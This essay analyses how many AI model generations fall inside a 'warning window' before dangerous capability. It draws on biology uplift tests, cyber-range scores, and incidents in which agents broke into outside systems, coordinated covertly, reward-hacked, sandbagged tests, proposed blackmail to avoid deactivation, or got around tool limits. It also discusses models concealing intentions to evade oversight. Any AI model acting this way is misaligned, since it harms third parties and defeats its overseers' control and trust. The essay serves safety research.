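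System cards are limited because developers normally publish them only when they release a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has deployed externally at its "High" level for AI self-improvement. The statement does not rule out that an internal model reached that level earlier.

### Voluntary measures and legal duties

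Most of these measures are voluntary. Anthropic chose to admit evaluators and has committed to wait 14 days before using a new model for internal AI research (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). OpenAI requires its models to go through an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, and he wants legislation to include them.

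California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their approach to managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. By default, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those internal risks every three months. State officials may learn of a danger from an internal model before the public does, because the law requires a public report on a specific new model only when the developer makes it available to others.

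SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to undermine its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model could break into another company's computers without meeting either condition.

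The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models generally begin when a developer places a model on the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before then. A developer that never releases a model may therefore avoid those duties, even if the model is more capable than any the public can use.

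## Documented cases, counted in generations

No AI has reached the danger level, so nobody can yet count the generations in a complete warning window, but developers and evaluators have published dated results that cover parts of one. Three sequences are long enough to count: tests of how much AI helps experts with dangerous biology, tests of how well it attacks a simulated computer network, and cases in which AI agents acted against instructions. In the biology and cyber tests, the models did what testers asked, so those counts measure how many models came between a partial ability and a more serious one.

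The counts include generations that a developer withheld from general release, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 do not count as new generations, because Anthropic already had Mythos Preview when it released them. Opus 4.1 is a borderline case because Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes it as an updated version of Opus 4, so some counts below are ranges.

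### Biology

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic therefore applied stricter protections, called ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution. Its previous best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had come out three months earlier, with no generation in between.

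Anthropic also has an upper threshold, which it defined at the time as the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. To see how close its models were, it asked PhD-level experts to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Some experts could use the model, while a control group had only the internet. Graders scored each protocol and counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18, any one of which would probably make the protocol useless. The *uplift* is the average score of the experts who used the model divided by the average score of the control group.

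| Model | Released | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | – | 0.403 | 9.6 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 days | 0.498 | 8.4 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 days | 0.668 | 5.8 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | – | 4.3 | – |

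Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal of growing capability. Opus 4.5 came very close to the uplift threshold. Experts who used Opus 4.6 scored lower and made more critical errors than those who had used Opus 4.5, even though the trend up to Opus 4.5 suggested that the next model would cross the threshold.

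Chance alone could explain both the approach to the threshold and the reversal. The uplift is the ratio of two group averages, so an unusually strong or weak group changes it. The figures for Opus 4.5 imply that its control group averaged 0.339. If that group had averaged 0.334, the uplift would have been exactly 2. If, for illustration, each group had ten experts and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for an uplift of 1.97 would run from about 1.3 to 3.0, which includes the results for both earlier models.

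The conditions also changed between trials, with experts getting twice as long to work with Opus 4.5 as with Opus 4. Comparing each group with its own control group only partly corrects for this, because a model may help more or less when people have more time. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic also gives the average for Opus 4.5 as 0.61 instead of the 0.668 published earlier. That difference is more than ten times the change of 0.005 in the control group's average that would have brought the uplift to 2.

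Anterola and colleagues suggest another explanation for the dip at Opus 4.6. Recent models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, and may then perform below their ability. A separate trial found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In it, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs worked on creative problems, and those who used a model scored about twice as high as those who didn't.

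After consulting experts, Anthropic then made one of its two tests stricter by lowering the limit for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, which it considers closer to what people would need in a real laboratory. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports the next result as an average of 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the original limit but is far above the new one.

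Whether a model has crossed the upper threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic now reserves it for help that could lead to damage far beyond that of COVID-19. When it released Opus 4.7, the company conceded that many existing models would qualify if the wording were read very literally, but said that this reading missed the risks its policy is about. In July 2026, 14 months and five or six generations after Opus 4, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was still below the threshold.

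### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish one. The scores below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and a table that Anterola and colleagues compiled.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
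|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with a smaller computing budget) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |

Mythos Preview's average number of steps could have been roughly predicted from the previous gain. The average for Anthropic's best model rose from 11 steps to 16 in about ten weeks, then to 22 with Mythos Preview about nine weeks later. At the pace of the first gain, Mythos Preview would have averaged about 20.

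The number of complete attacks stayed at zero until Mythos Preview, so it was no use as an early warning. Steady improvement can produce this pattern because a complete attack requires 32 successes in a row. Suppose a model has the same chance p of succeeding at every step and stops at its first failure. Its chance of completing the attack is p³², and the average number of steps it completes is p + p² + … + p³². An average of 11 steps corresponds to an 8% chance of a complete attack, 16 steps to 22%, and 22 steps to 46%. The real models completed fewer attacks than this, perhaps because some steps are harder than others, but the chance of finishing would still rise much faster than the average number of steps.

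Ten attempts are also too few to rule out an occasional success. A model that completes a fifth of its attacks would fail all ten about 11% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may already have had some chance of completing one.

OpenAI's models provided less warning than Anthropic's. Their average doubled from about 11 steps to 22 between February and April. AISI also tested GPT-5.4, which came out between the February and April models. It can't have averaged more than 16 steps, because Opus 4.6 was the second-best model when AISI published its results. At least six of the 11 additional steps therefore came with GPT-5.5. But Mythos Preview, a rival's model, had already provided warning by reaching the same average two weeks earlier.

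Mythos Preview kept improving under the same name, so a count based on model names would miss the gain. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed.

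Progress on particular skills may also have been less steady than the average suggests. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, although its lead in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Seven months is longer than the time between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

Earlier scores could help only if someone was ready to act on them. Anthropic's safety policy had no threshold for cyber capability in April, because the company had never set one before dropping the category in February. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from general release. OpenAI's policy had a threshold, and the company added safeguards when GPT-5.5 crossed it.

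AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the models. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Amodei still treated the model as proof that AI poses real risks to cybersecurity in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thought biological risks might follow soon, and serious risks from autonomous AI might come not long after.

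### Agents that acted against instructions

Researchers had seen AI models pursue goals in unintended ways long before any caused an incident outside the laboratory. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Opus 4 includes a chapter on *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score on a task by a route its designers did not intend. Another early sign came in staged scenarios, where Claude suggested blackmail as a way to avoid deactivation, according to Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic’s Claude AI model*.

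The first known break-in by a Claude model happened in January 2026, when an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 got into a third party's system, as SecurityWeek reported. This was about eight months after Opus 4, with two or three generations in between. The testers had wrongly told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), so the incident differs from a deliberate escape.

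Anthropic began searching its test records only after OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident in July, according to Axios. It first found three other break-ins, the earliest from April (Willison, 2026), and then found the January case in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Claude models had therefore broken into real systems six months before OpenAI's incident, but the break-ins gave no warning because nobody knew about them.

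OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. The agents were trying to pass their tests, many of which no OpenAI model had ever solved.

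Agents that were supposed to work separately had also found a way to communicate. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board and 684 joined the attack. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Others recognised that the activity was wrong and refused.

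OpenAI had about two months of warning, all of it from the same batch of research models. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of these warnings. They fixed the immediate problem and allowed testing to resume, and agents broke into Hugging Face within a week. OpenAI had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

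The failure also grew within a single generation. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that unauthorised communication and elaborate cheating had become more common as training went on. Anyone comparing checkpoints for these behaviours could have seen the trend before the July tests.

Later incidents did not become steadily worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. The milder cases that Anthropic disclosed in October included submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a browsing tool.

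Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In July, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Models below the frontier can also misbehave visibly, so failures do not always appear in order of capability.

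### The same fault in a more capable system

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that the limited damage from OpenAI's incident should not reassure anyone, because a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for limits could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, such a group might be able to take over computers across the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer that produces a new generation every 77 days, as Anthropic recently has with Fable, would produce between two and five generations in that time.

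The argument depends on the fault persisting while capability grows. Developers are trying to correct it, and OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that accompany ChatGPT. The July agents ran without those protections. But developers are likely to turn protections off in internal tests, and a correction that works in ChatGPT doesn't help a model that runs without it. Amodei's conclusion about severity is therefore better supported than his timetable, which he presents as a worry and does not derive from a measured trend.

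### The counts

The table gives the number of generations between the model that showed the first sign and the model in the later event, counting neither. If the later event has not happened, the table includes every generation since the first sign.

| Sequence | First sign | Later event | Time | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, original limit on critical failures | Opus 4, May 2025 | Mythos Preview meets the limit, April 2026 | 11 months | 3 or 4 |
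| Biology, upper threshold | Opus 4, May 2025 | Not crossed by July 2026 | At least 14 months | At least 5 or 6 |
| Cyber | Opus 4.5 averages 11 steps, November 2025 | Mythos Preview completes the attack, April 2026 | 4½ months | 1 |
| Agents at Anthropic | Reward hacking in Opus 4, May 2025 | Opus 4.6 checkpoint breaks into a real system, January 2026 | 8 months | 2 or 3 |
| Agents at OpenAI | First unauthorised message, May 2026 | Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | 2 months | 0 |
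| Agents at Anthropic, danger level | First break-in, January 2026 | Not reached by early December 2026 | At least 10 months | At least 4 or 5 |

The starting points could be chosen only in hindsight. If the first sign in the cyber sequence is the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, the count falls from one to zero and the interval from four and a half months to two. The agent sequences could start much earlier. OpenAI traces reward hacking back about a decade, to an AI that learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting points without finishing the race. Counting from there would add many generations but would not measure how much useful warning people had.

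A first sign is also easier to find once something serious has followed it. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its margin for ruling out the upper biology threshold was narrowing and that it expected later models to be harder to assess. Five months later it had not declared the threshold crossed. The warning may still prove correct, but a list of only the warnings that came true would leave it out.

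The three sequences are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since Opus 4.6 appears in all three and most of the evidence comes from one company. The later events are also far from the danger level. They involved meeting a limit on errors in a written protocol and completing an attack on an undefended network, not making a weapon or escaping human control.

The unfinished sequences also make it hard to calculate a reliable average. The four completed sequences contain between zero and four generations, while the two unfinished ones already contain at least four. Short sequences finish sooner, so averaging only the completed ones would make the typical sequence look shorter than it is. Including the unfinished ones at their present length would reduce the error but not remove it, because nobody knows how many more generations they will contain.

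## Whether one generation could skip the whole window

No documented sequence of failures covers a complete warning window, so none can settle whether one generation could skip a whole window. The skip formula implies that this would take a step larger than the window's width. The answer therefore depends on both step size and window width, although much of the debate mentions only step size. Even when every step is small, the window can pass without a warning, because the models inside it may hide their failures or people may dismiss the failures they see.

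### The argument that a slightly worse model comes first

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a widely discussed argument that AI progress would be gradual. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, he argued, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI would already be extremely valuable, so developers would want to build it as soon as they could. Christiano reasoned that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone would have had reason to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, because it would have earned them six months of enormous profits. If investors think this way, the weaker system arrives first and people get to see it.

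Gradual progress in this sense can still be very fast. Christiano's test is whether the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years. He later gave a probability of about 30% to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it. A developer that produces a generation every 77 days would produce about 19 in four years, but the warning window might not last that long.

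The same reasoning applies to AI that speeds up AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an expectation that AI will speed up its own development slightly at first, then modestly, and only then dramatically. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is consistent with this order but doesn't show how long the modest phase will last. The review also covers a stricter view, that bottlenecks will stretch the move from human-level to far superhuman AI over years.

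Christiano's argument works best for abilities that customers pay for. He points out that features nobody is trying to improve often change rapidly, and he uses this to explain why humans are so much better than chimpanzees at technology. Evolution wasn't selecting for technological skill, so it could appear quickly as a by-product. Developers do try to improve coding and research, but hardly anyone is trying to make AI better at hiding its intentions or resisting shutdown. Those abilities could also jump as by-products, and they directly affect whether people can contain a model.

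### Large breaks in the history of technology

AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five clearly brought between ten years and a century. For example, explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

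About a third of the trends contained at least one clear century-sized break. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which also counted less certain cases, found breaks worth at least ten years of progress in 20 of the 38 trends. But the researchers chose many of the trends because they suspected a break, so Grace treats the share as an upper bound at best. Clear century-sized breaks made up 1.4% of new data points but accounted for 14% of all progress.

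The study found no substantial break in either of the two AI trends it included, chess and image recognition. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that no argument so far gives good reason to think a large break is more likely in AI than in other technologies, but it calls the question open.

This is weaker evidence against a skip than it looks, because AI Impacts counted only breaks of ten years or more. A 2008 chess result was four years ahead of its trend and the image-recognition system AlexNet was a few years ahead, so neither counted. But a four-year jump could cross any window that would have taken less than four years at the earlier pace. Ten years of progress at the recent rate would be 140 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, seven times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, so a step could skip the window and still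 be far too small for AI Impacts to count.

The study also found that trends tracking a particular feature of a product, such as a gun's rate of fire, jumped much more than others. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 breaks each, including the uncertain ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's point about features that nobody is working hard to improve. Breaks tended to come with a lasting change of pace, as happened when reasoning models arrived. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a break.

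Several jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster from 1903 onwards, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles non-stop. The first non-stop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. In 1957, the first intercontinental missile similarly cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks people could have predicted this jump by tracking the speed of rockets, since a ballistic missile must be very fast to travel that far. A sudden increase in danger therefore need not be a surprise if someone is already measuring the factors that produce it.

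### How a step could be large enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky debated Christiano's essay with him in 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful technology has precursors but denied that the precursors have proportionate effects. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the design of the human brain but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

Yudkowsky also used the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each round of the reaction produces 0.999 times as many neutrons as the one before, only about one in 22,000 remains after 10,000 rounds. If the factor is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. He expects self-improving AI to behave similarly, with each improvement leading to smaller ones below some threshold and to larger ones above it. An AI that was mediocre at improving itself would still come before one that was great at it, but perhaps by only a month, or an hour.

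Whether one generation could skip the whole window depends mostly on how wide the window is. If a small improvement separates an AI that people can contain from one that they can't, an ordinary generation is enough to skip it. Others think the window is wide. One participant in the online discussion *contra collier on iabied* expects a "pretty huge range" of capability in which AI surpasses human experts but still can't take over by itself. Neither side offers a measurement, and the width may depend on how well people prepare their defences.

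Yudkowsky's examples of large steps include AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected. Christiano replied that such jumps are easier in fields where little money has been spent. He expected companies to invest enormous sums in general AI before it became dangerous, leaving less room for one team to leap ahead. Companies have since invested heavily, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put spending on AI infrastructure at hundreds of billions of dollars. But the budget for a single model can still jump. The report estimated that a leading training run cost about $500 million in computing power and that the next generation would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, or 2 to 20 times as much.

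A new training method is more likely than a bigger budget to cause a large step, because it can deliver gains that would have taken a long time with the old method. The move to reasoning models added between seven and eight ECI points at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Another change of that size could skip a window narrower than that, but it would not by itself skip one of 15 or 20 points, and nobody knows how wide the window is.

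A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that a better algorithm might have a far larger effect. Some algorithms change how quickly a problem's difficulty grows with its size, which can make a hopeless task easy. Christiano replied that he knew of no such case with significant economic impact, and that even one example would make him more sympathetic to the idea. The commenter could offer only an unpublished result in a niche field.

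### Sudden gains on single tasks

Researchers have argued for years about whether language models gain individual abilities suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models performed no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then performed far better. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, quotes their definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks among the examples.

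Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time answers correctly 0.1% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

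*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler version. Let a model's underlying score be z = a log s + b, where s is its scale and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in scale then adds the same amount to z. If the test records a pass only when z exceeds a threshold τ, the result is 0 at every scale where z is at or below τ and 1 at every larger scale.

But scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a reply by Du and colleagues, who compared models by *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On certain tasks, performance rose sharply only once the loss fell below a particular level, even when they used scores that gave partial credit.

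*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that draws on both sides. The researchers trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of random starting points. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40. At many model sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well and others failing, although the models differed only in their starting points. As model size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers used a score with no pass mark.

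On this account, the jumps in individual models are real, but the probability of a jump changes smoothly. A developer who trains one leading model at a time sees only the jumps. Suppose three successive generations have independent chances of 10%, 50% and 90% of acquiring some ability. The ability first appears in the first generation 10% of the time, in the second 45% of the time and in the third about 40% of the time. In each case, it seems to appear suddenly. Luck can also help, because a weaker model may acquire a dangerous ability early, while people can still contain it.

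Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same effect within training runs. They used Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved checkpoints throughout training, with ten runs at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared once. The probability a model gave the correct answer stayed very low for much of the run, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the jump could take less than 1% of training. The timing varied randomly between runs, but larger models learned the task earlier on average and more reliably.

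*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of research into how models work internally, concludes that testing checkpoints for dangerous abilities offers limited assurance about the final model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, accepting that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, but noting that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are. Its example is the addition of large numbers, where existing models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step.

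The clearest experiments involve narrow tasks and models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. Escaping human control would probably require many skills together, so progress towards it could be smoother than on a single puzzle. But Schaeffer's reply is less reassuring about danger than about test scores, because if an escape attempt fails unless every part of it succeeds, all-or-nothing scoring is the right way to measure the danger. Smoother measures, such as the average number of steps completed in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, are still useful for forecasting.

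### How a smooth average can hide a jump

Suppose an index is the simple average of 50 tests. If a model goes from 0% to 100% on one of them and stays the same on the others, the index rises by only two points. Someone watching the index would see an ordinary gain, even if that one test measured the ability to break out of a secure computer.

Average capability can rise smoothly even if each ability appears suddenly. If 1,000 abilities each appear at a random moment during training, about ten will appear in any 1% of the run, give or take three or so, and the total will rise at a nearly steady rate. Baherwani and colleagues describe a similar contrast between a model's overall loss, which falls smoothly, and particular skills, which arrive abruptly. A smooth trend in general capability is therefore good evidence about the next model's general capability, but much weaker evidence about whether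 it will have any particular ability.

Whether a jump in one ability could carry a model across the whole window depends on what else the model can already do. If it can plan, deceive and earn money but can't hack well, a sudden gain in hacking could take it straight to the danger level, much as a longer range took aeroplanes straight to the Atlantic record. If it lacks several of the necessary abilities, they will probably arrive at different times, with models in between. A large step is therefore more plausible late in the window, when few abilities are missing, so a step is more likely to skip the last and most informative part of the window than all of it.

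Researchers may eventually be able to predict an ability by looking inside the model before the ability appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that an ability can appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. Baherwani and colleagues traced the leaps in their models' abilities to changes in *attention patterns*, which determine which parts of the earlier text a model uses. When they copied the later patterns into the checkpoint from just before the leap, that checkpoint gained most of the ability. But they found the relevant patterns by comparing checkpoints from before and after the leap, so the method can't yet predict an ability that nobody has seen.

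### Models that avoid failing visibly

A version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, from an online forum, uses three levels of capability. At level X, where the writer places current models, AI can do damage only in artificial scenarios. At level Y it could do real but limited harm, and at level Z it could destroy humanity. The writer agrees that developers are unlikely to jump from X to Z without building a model at Y, but expects that model to do nothing alarming. It would wait, because moderate harm would lead people to shut it down or supervise it more closely.

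Yudkowsky made a similar point in his debate with Christiano. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a strong reason not to act, because people would probably catch it, but that reason disappears once the AI is certain it can hide everything. A small improvement in its ability to conceal things could therefore change its behaviour completely.

This would leave people without any warning only if the model wanted something that limited harm wouldn't achieve, judged correctly what people would notice, and had a way to benefit from waiting even though its developer would soon replace it. According to the forum argument, the model could benefit by passing its goals to its successor through the training data it helps to write. The writer assumes that this would work well but gives no evidence for it.

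The model would also have to be consistent. Suppose it misjudges the risk of detection in one task out of a million, and people give it ten million tasks. It would make ten visible mistakes on average, and the chance that it made none would be about 0.005% if the mistakes were independent. But copies of one model tend to reason alike, so they may all avoid the same mistakes.

Some of the conditions for concealment are becoming easier to meet. Leading models are recognising tests more often, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that they are also becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

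The usual reply is that less careful models will fail first, and openly. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, mentions two reasons people expect this. Weak models may try and fail many times before any model is capable of serious harm. And when many independent actors could each take some rash action, the most reckless one is enough to make it happen. Recent events support the reply, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and even a small Claude model sent the police a false tip.

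These failures make it unlikely that the whole window will pass without visible incidents. They don't show that the most capable models in it will fail openly, because a model that successfully held back would leave no incident to report. The forum argument is therefore more convincing for the upper part of the window than for the whole. People might see many clumsy failures near the bottom and then few or none, which they could easily mistake for success.

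### Failures that people see and explain away

Branwen doubts that visible failures will persuade people. He calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because nothing terrible happens in one. He expects an early attempt at deception or violence to look amateurish, like a small child threatening to kill an adult. His example is Sydney, the personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot and threatened some of its users. Since Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, people found them funny, and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch.

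A near miss can make people more careful, but it can also convince them that the danger was exaggerated, since they survived it. Branwen compares this to the *normalisation of deviance* that precedes many industrial accidents, where people get used to warning signs because nothing bad follows immediately. OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern, since staff had noticed warning signs and still allowed testing to resume.

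Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?* that each failure may be only slightly worse than the last. If an AI tries a little harder to escape this year than last, it isn't news. They call this the "Lemoine effect", and fear that people will still see escape attempts as old news when one succeeds. They list AI systems that have cheated on coding problems, pretended to share their developers' aims and tried to overwrite a successor, and describe the public response as a collective shrug.

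People might learn the wrong lesson even from a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any survivable disaster to come from a relatively weak AI, so people could blame something other than the prospect of superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that they needed to build a better AI quickly to defend against the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that COVID-19 drew attention to possible laboratory leaks but did not lead to a global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

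The quality of the response to a failure matters as well as its strength, as the comparison with spaceflight shows. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers traced its probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant line. They corrected the design, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. AI companies usually can't trace a model's misbehaviour to a particular fault, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

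In 2026, OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in by pausing some of its training for two weeks, but it still released GPT-6 Astra in September. The known incidents did limited damage, so it is hard to say how much a more frightening failure would have changed the response.

A comment in the discussion *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* raises a further problem, which remains even if people take every failure seriously. People can learn from failures only below some level of capability, because above it a failure kills them. A correction developed below that level therefore has to work the first time it is used above it, however many small steps come before. More generations give people more practice and bring the last test closer to the real conditions, but people still can't test the final step in a way they would survive if it failed.

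### When each outcome is likely

Several generations are likely to fall within the window if it is wide, danger depends on many skills, and several developers are close together. The clearest evidence against small steps would be a model that completes most attacks of some kind when its predecessor, tested just as thoroughly, made no partial progress on them. A jump from zero complete attacks to several is weaker evidence, since it can happen even when the underlying skill improves steadily.

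One generation is most likely to skip the whole window if the window is narrow and the developer changes its training method, increases its budget sharply or waits a long time between models. Evaluators could test how likely a skip is by publishing forecasts of specific dangerous abilities before each training run. If those forecasts stayed accurate through another change of method as big as the move to reasoning models, a skip would look less likely. Accurate forecasts of general capability would be much weaker evidence.

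Concealment is the main danger if models can tell when people are watching, have goals that extend beyond their own deployment, and influence how developers train their successors. Records of highly capable models misbehaving even when they expected to be caught would count against concealment being the main danger. A lack of incidents would not, because neither a safe model nor one waiting for a better time to misbehave would cause any.

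People are most likely to explain failures away when the failures are frequent, harmless and easy to patch, and when rivals are about to release something better. The best evidence against this would be a company holding back a profitable model for longer than its usual release interval because of a failure that hurt nobody. OpenAI's two-week pause was much shorter than that, and came only after its agents had broken into another company.

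## Rules that control the spacing between generations

Companies and governments can change how many models fall inside a warning window. They can require tests partway through a step, so that a warning can appear in a checkpoint before the finished model exists, or they can delay the next step. These rules can give people more time, more models to examine, or smaller gains between models, but a rule that helps with one of these can make another worse.

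### Tests at set amounts of computing power

Early company safety policies tied testing to *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a developer doubles its computing power and finds a method that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* (2023) committed the company to testing for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's policy, quotes the company's 2023 promise to evaluate its leading models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for a test at every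 sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

These rules break a large step into smaller ones. If a new model uses 20 times the effective compute of the last one, a sixfold rule requires one test along the way, a fourfold rule requires two, and a twofold rule requires four.

### How a safety buffer works

A model can become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic therefore added a *safety buffer* by designing its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

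If the alarm level is 1 unit of effective compute, the danger begins at 6 units. In the worst case, the company tests a model just before it reaches 1 unit, and the model passes. The next test comes just before 4 units and raises the alarm. Effective compute would still have to grow by half before the model became dangerous. The sixfold buffer works because it is larger than the fourfold interval between tests.

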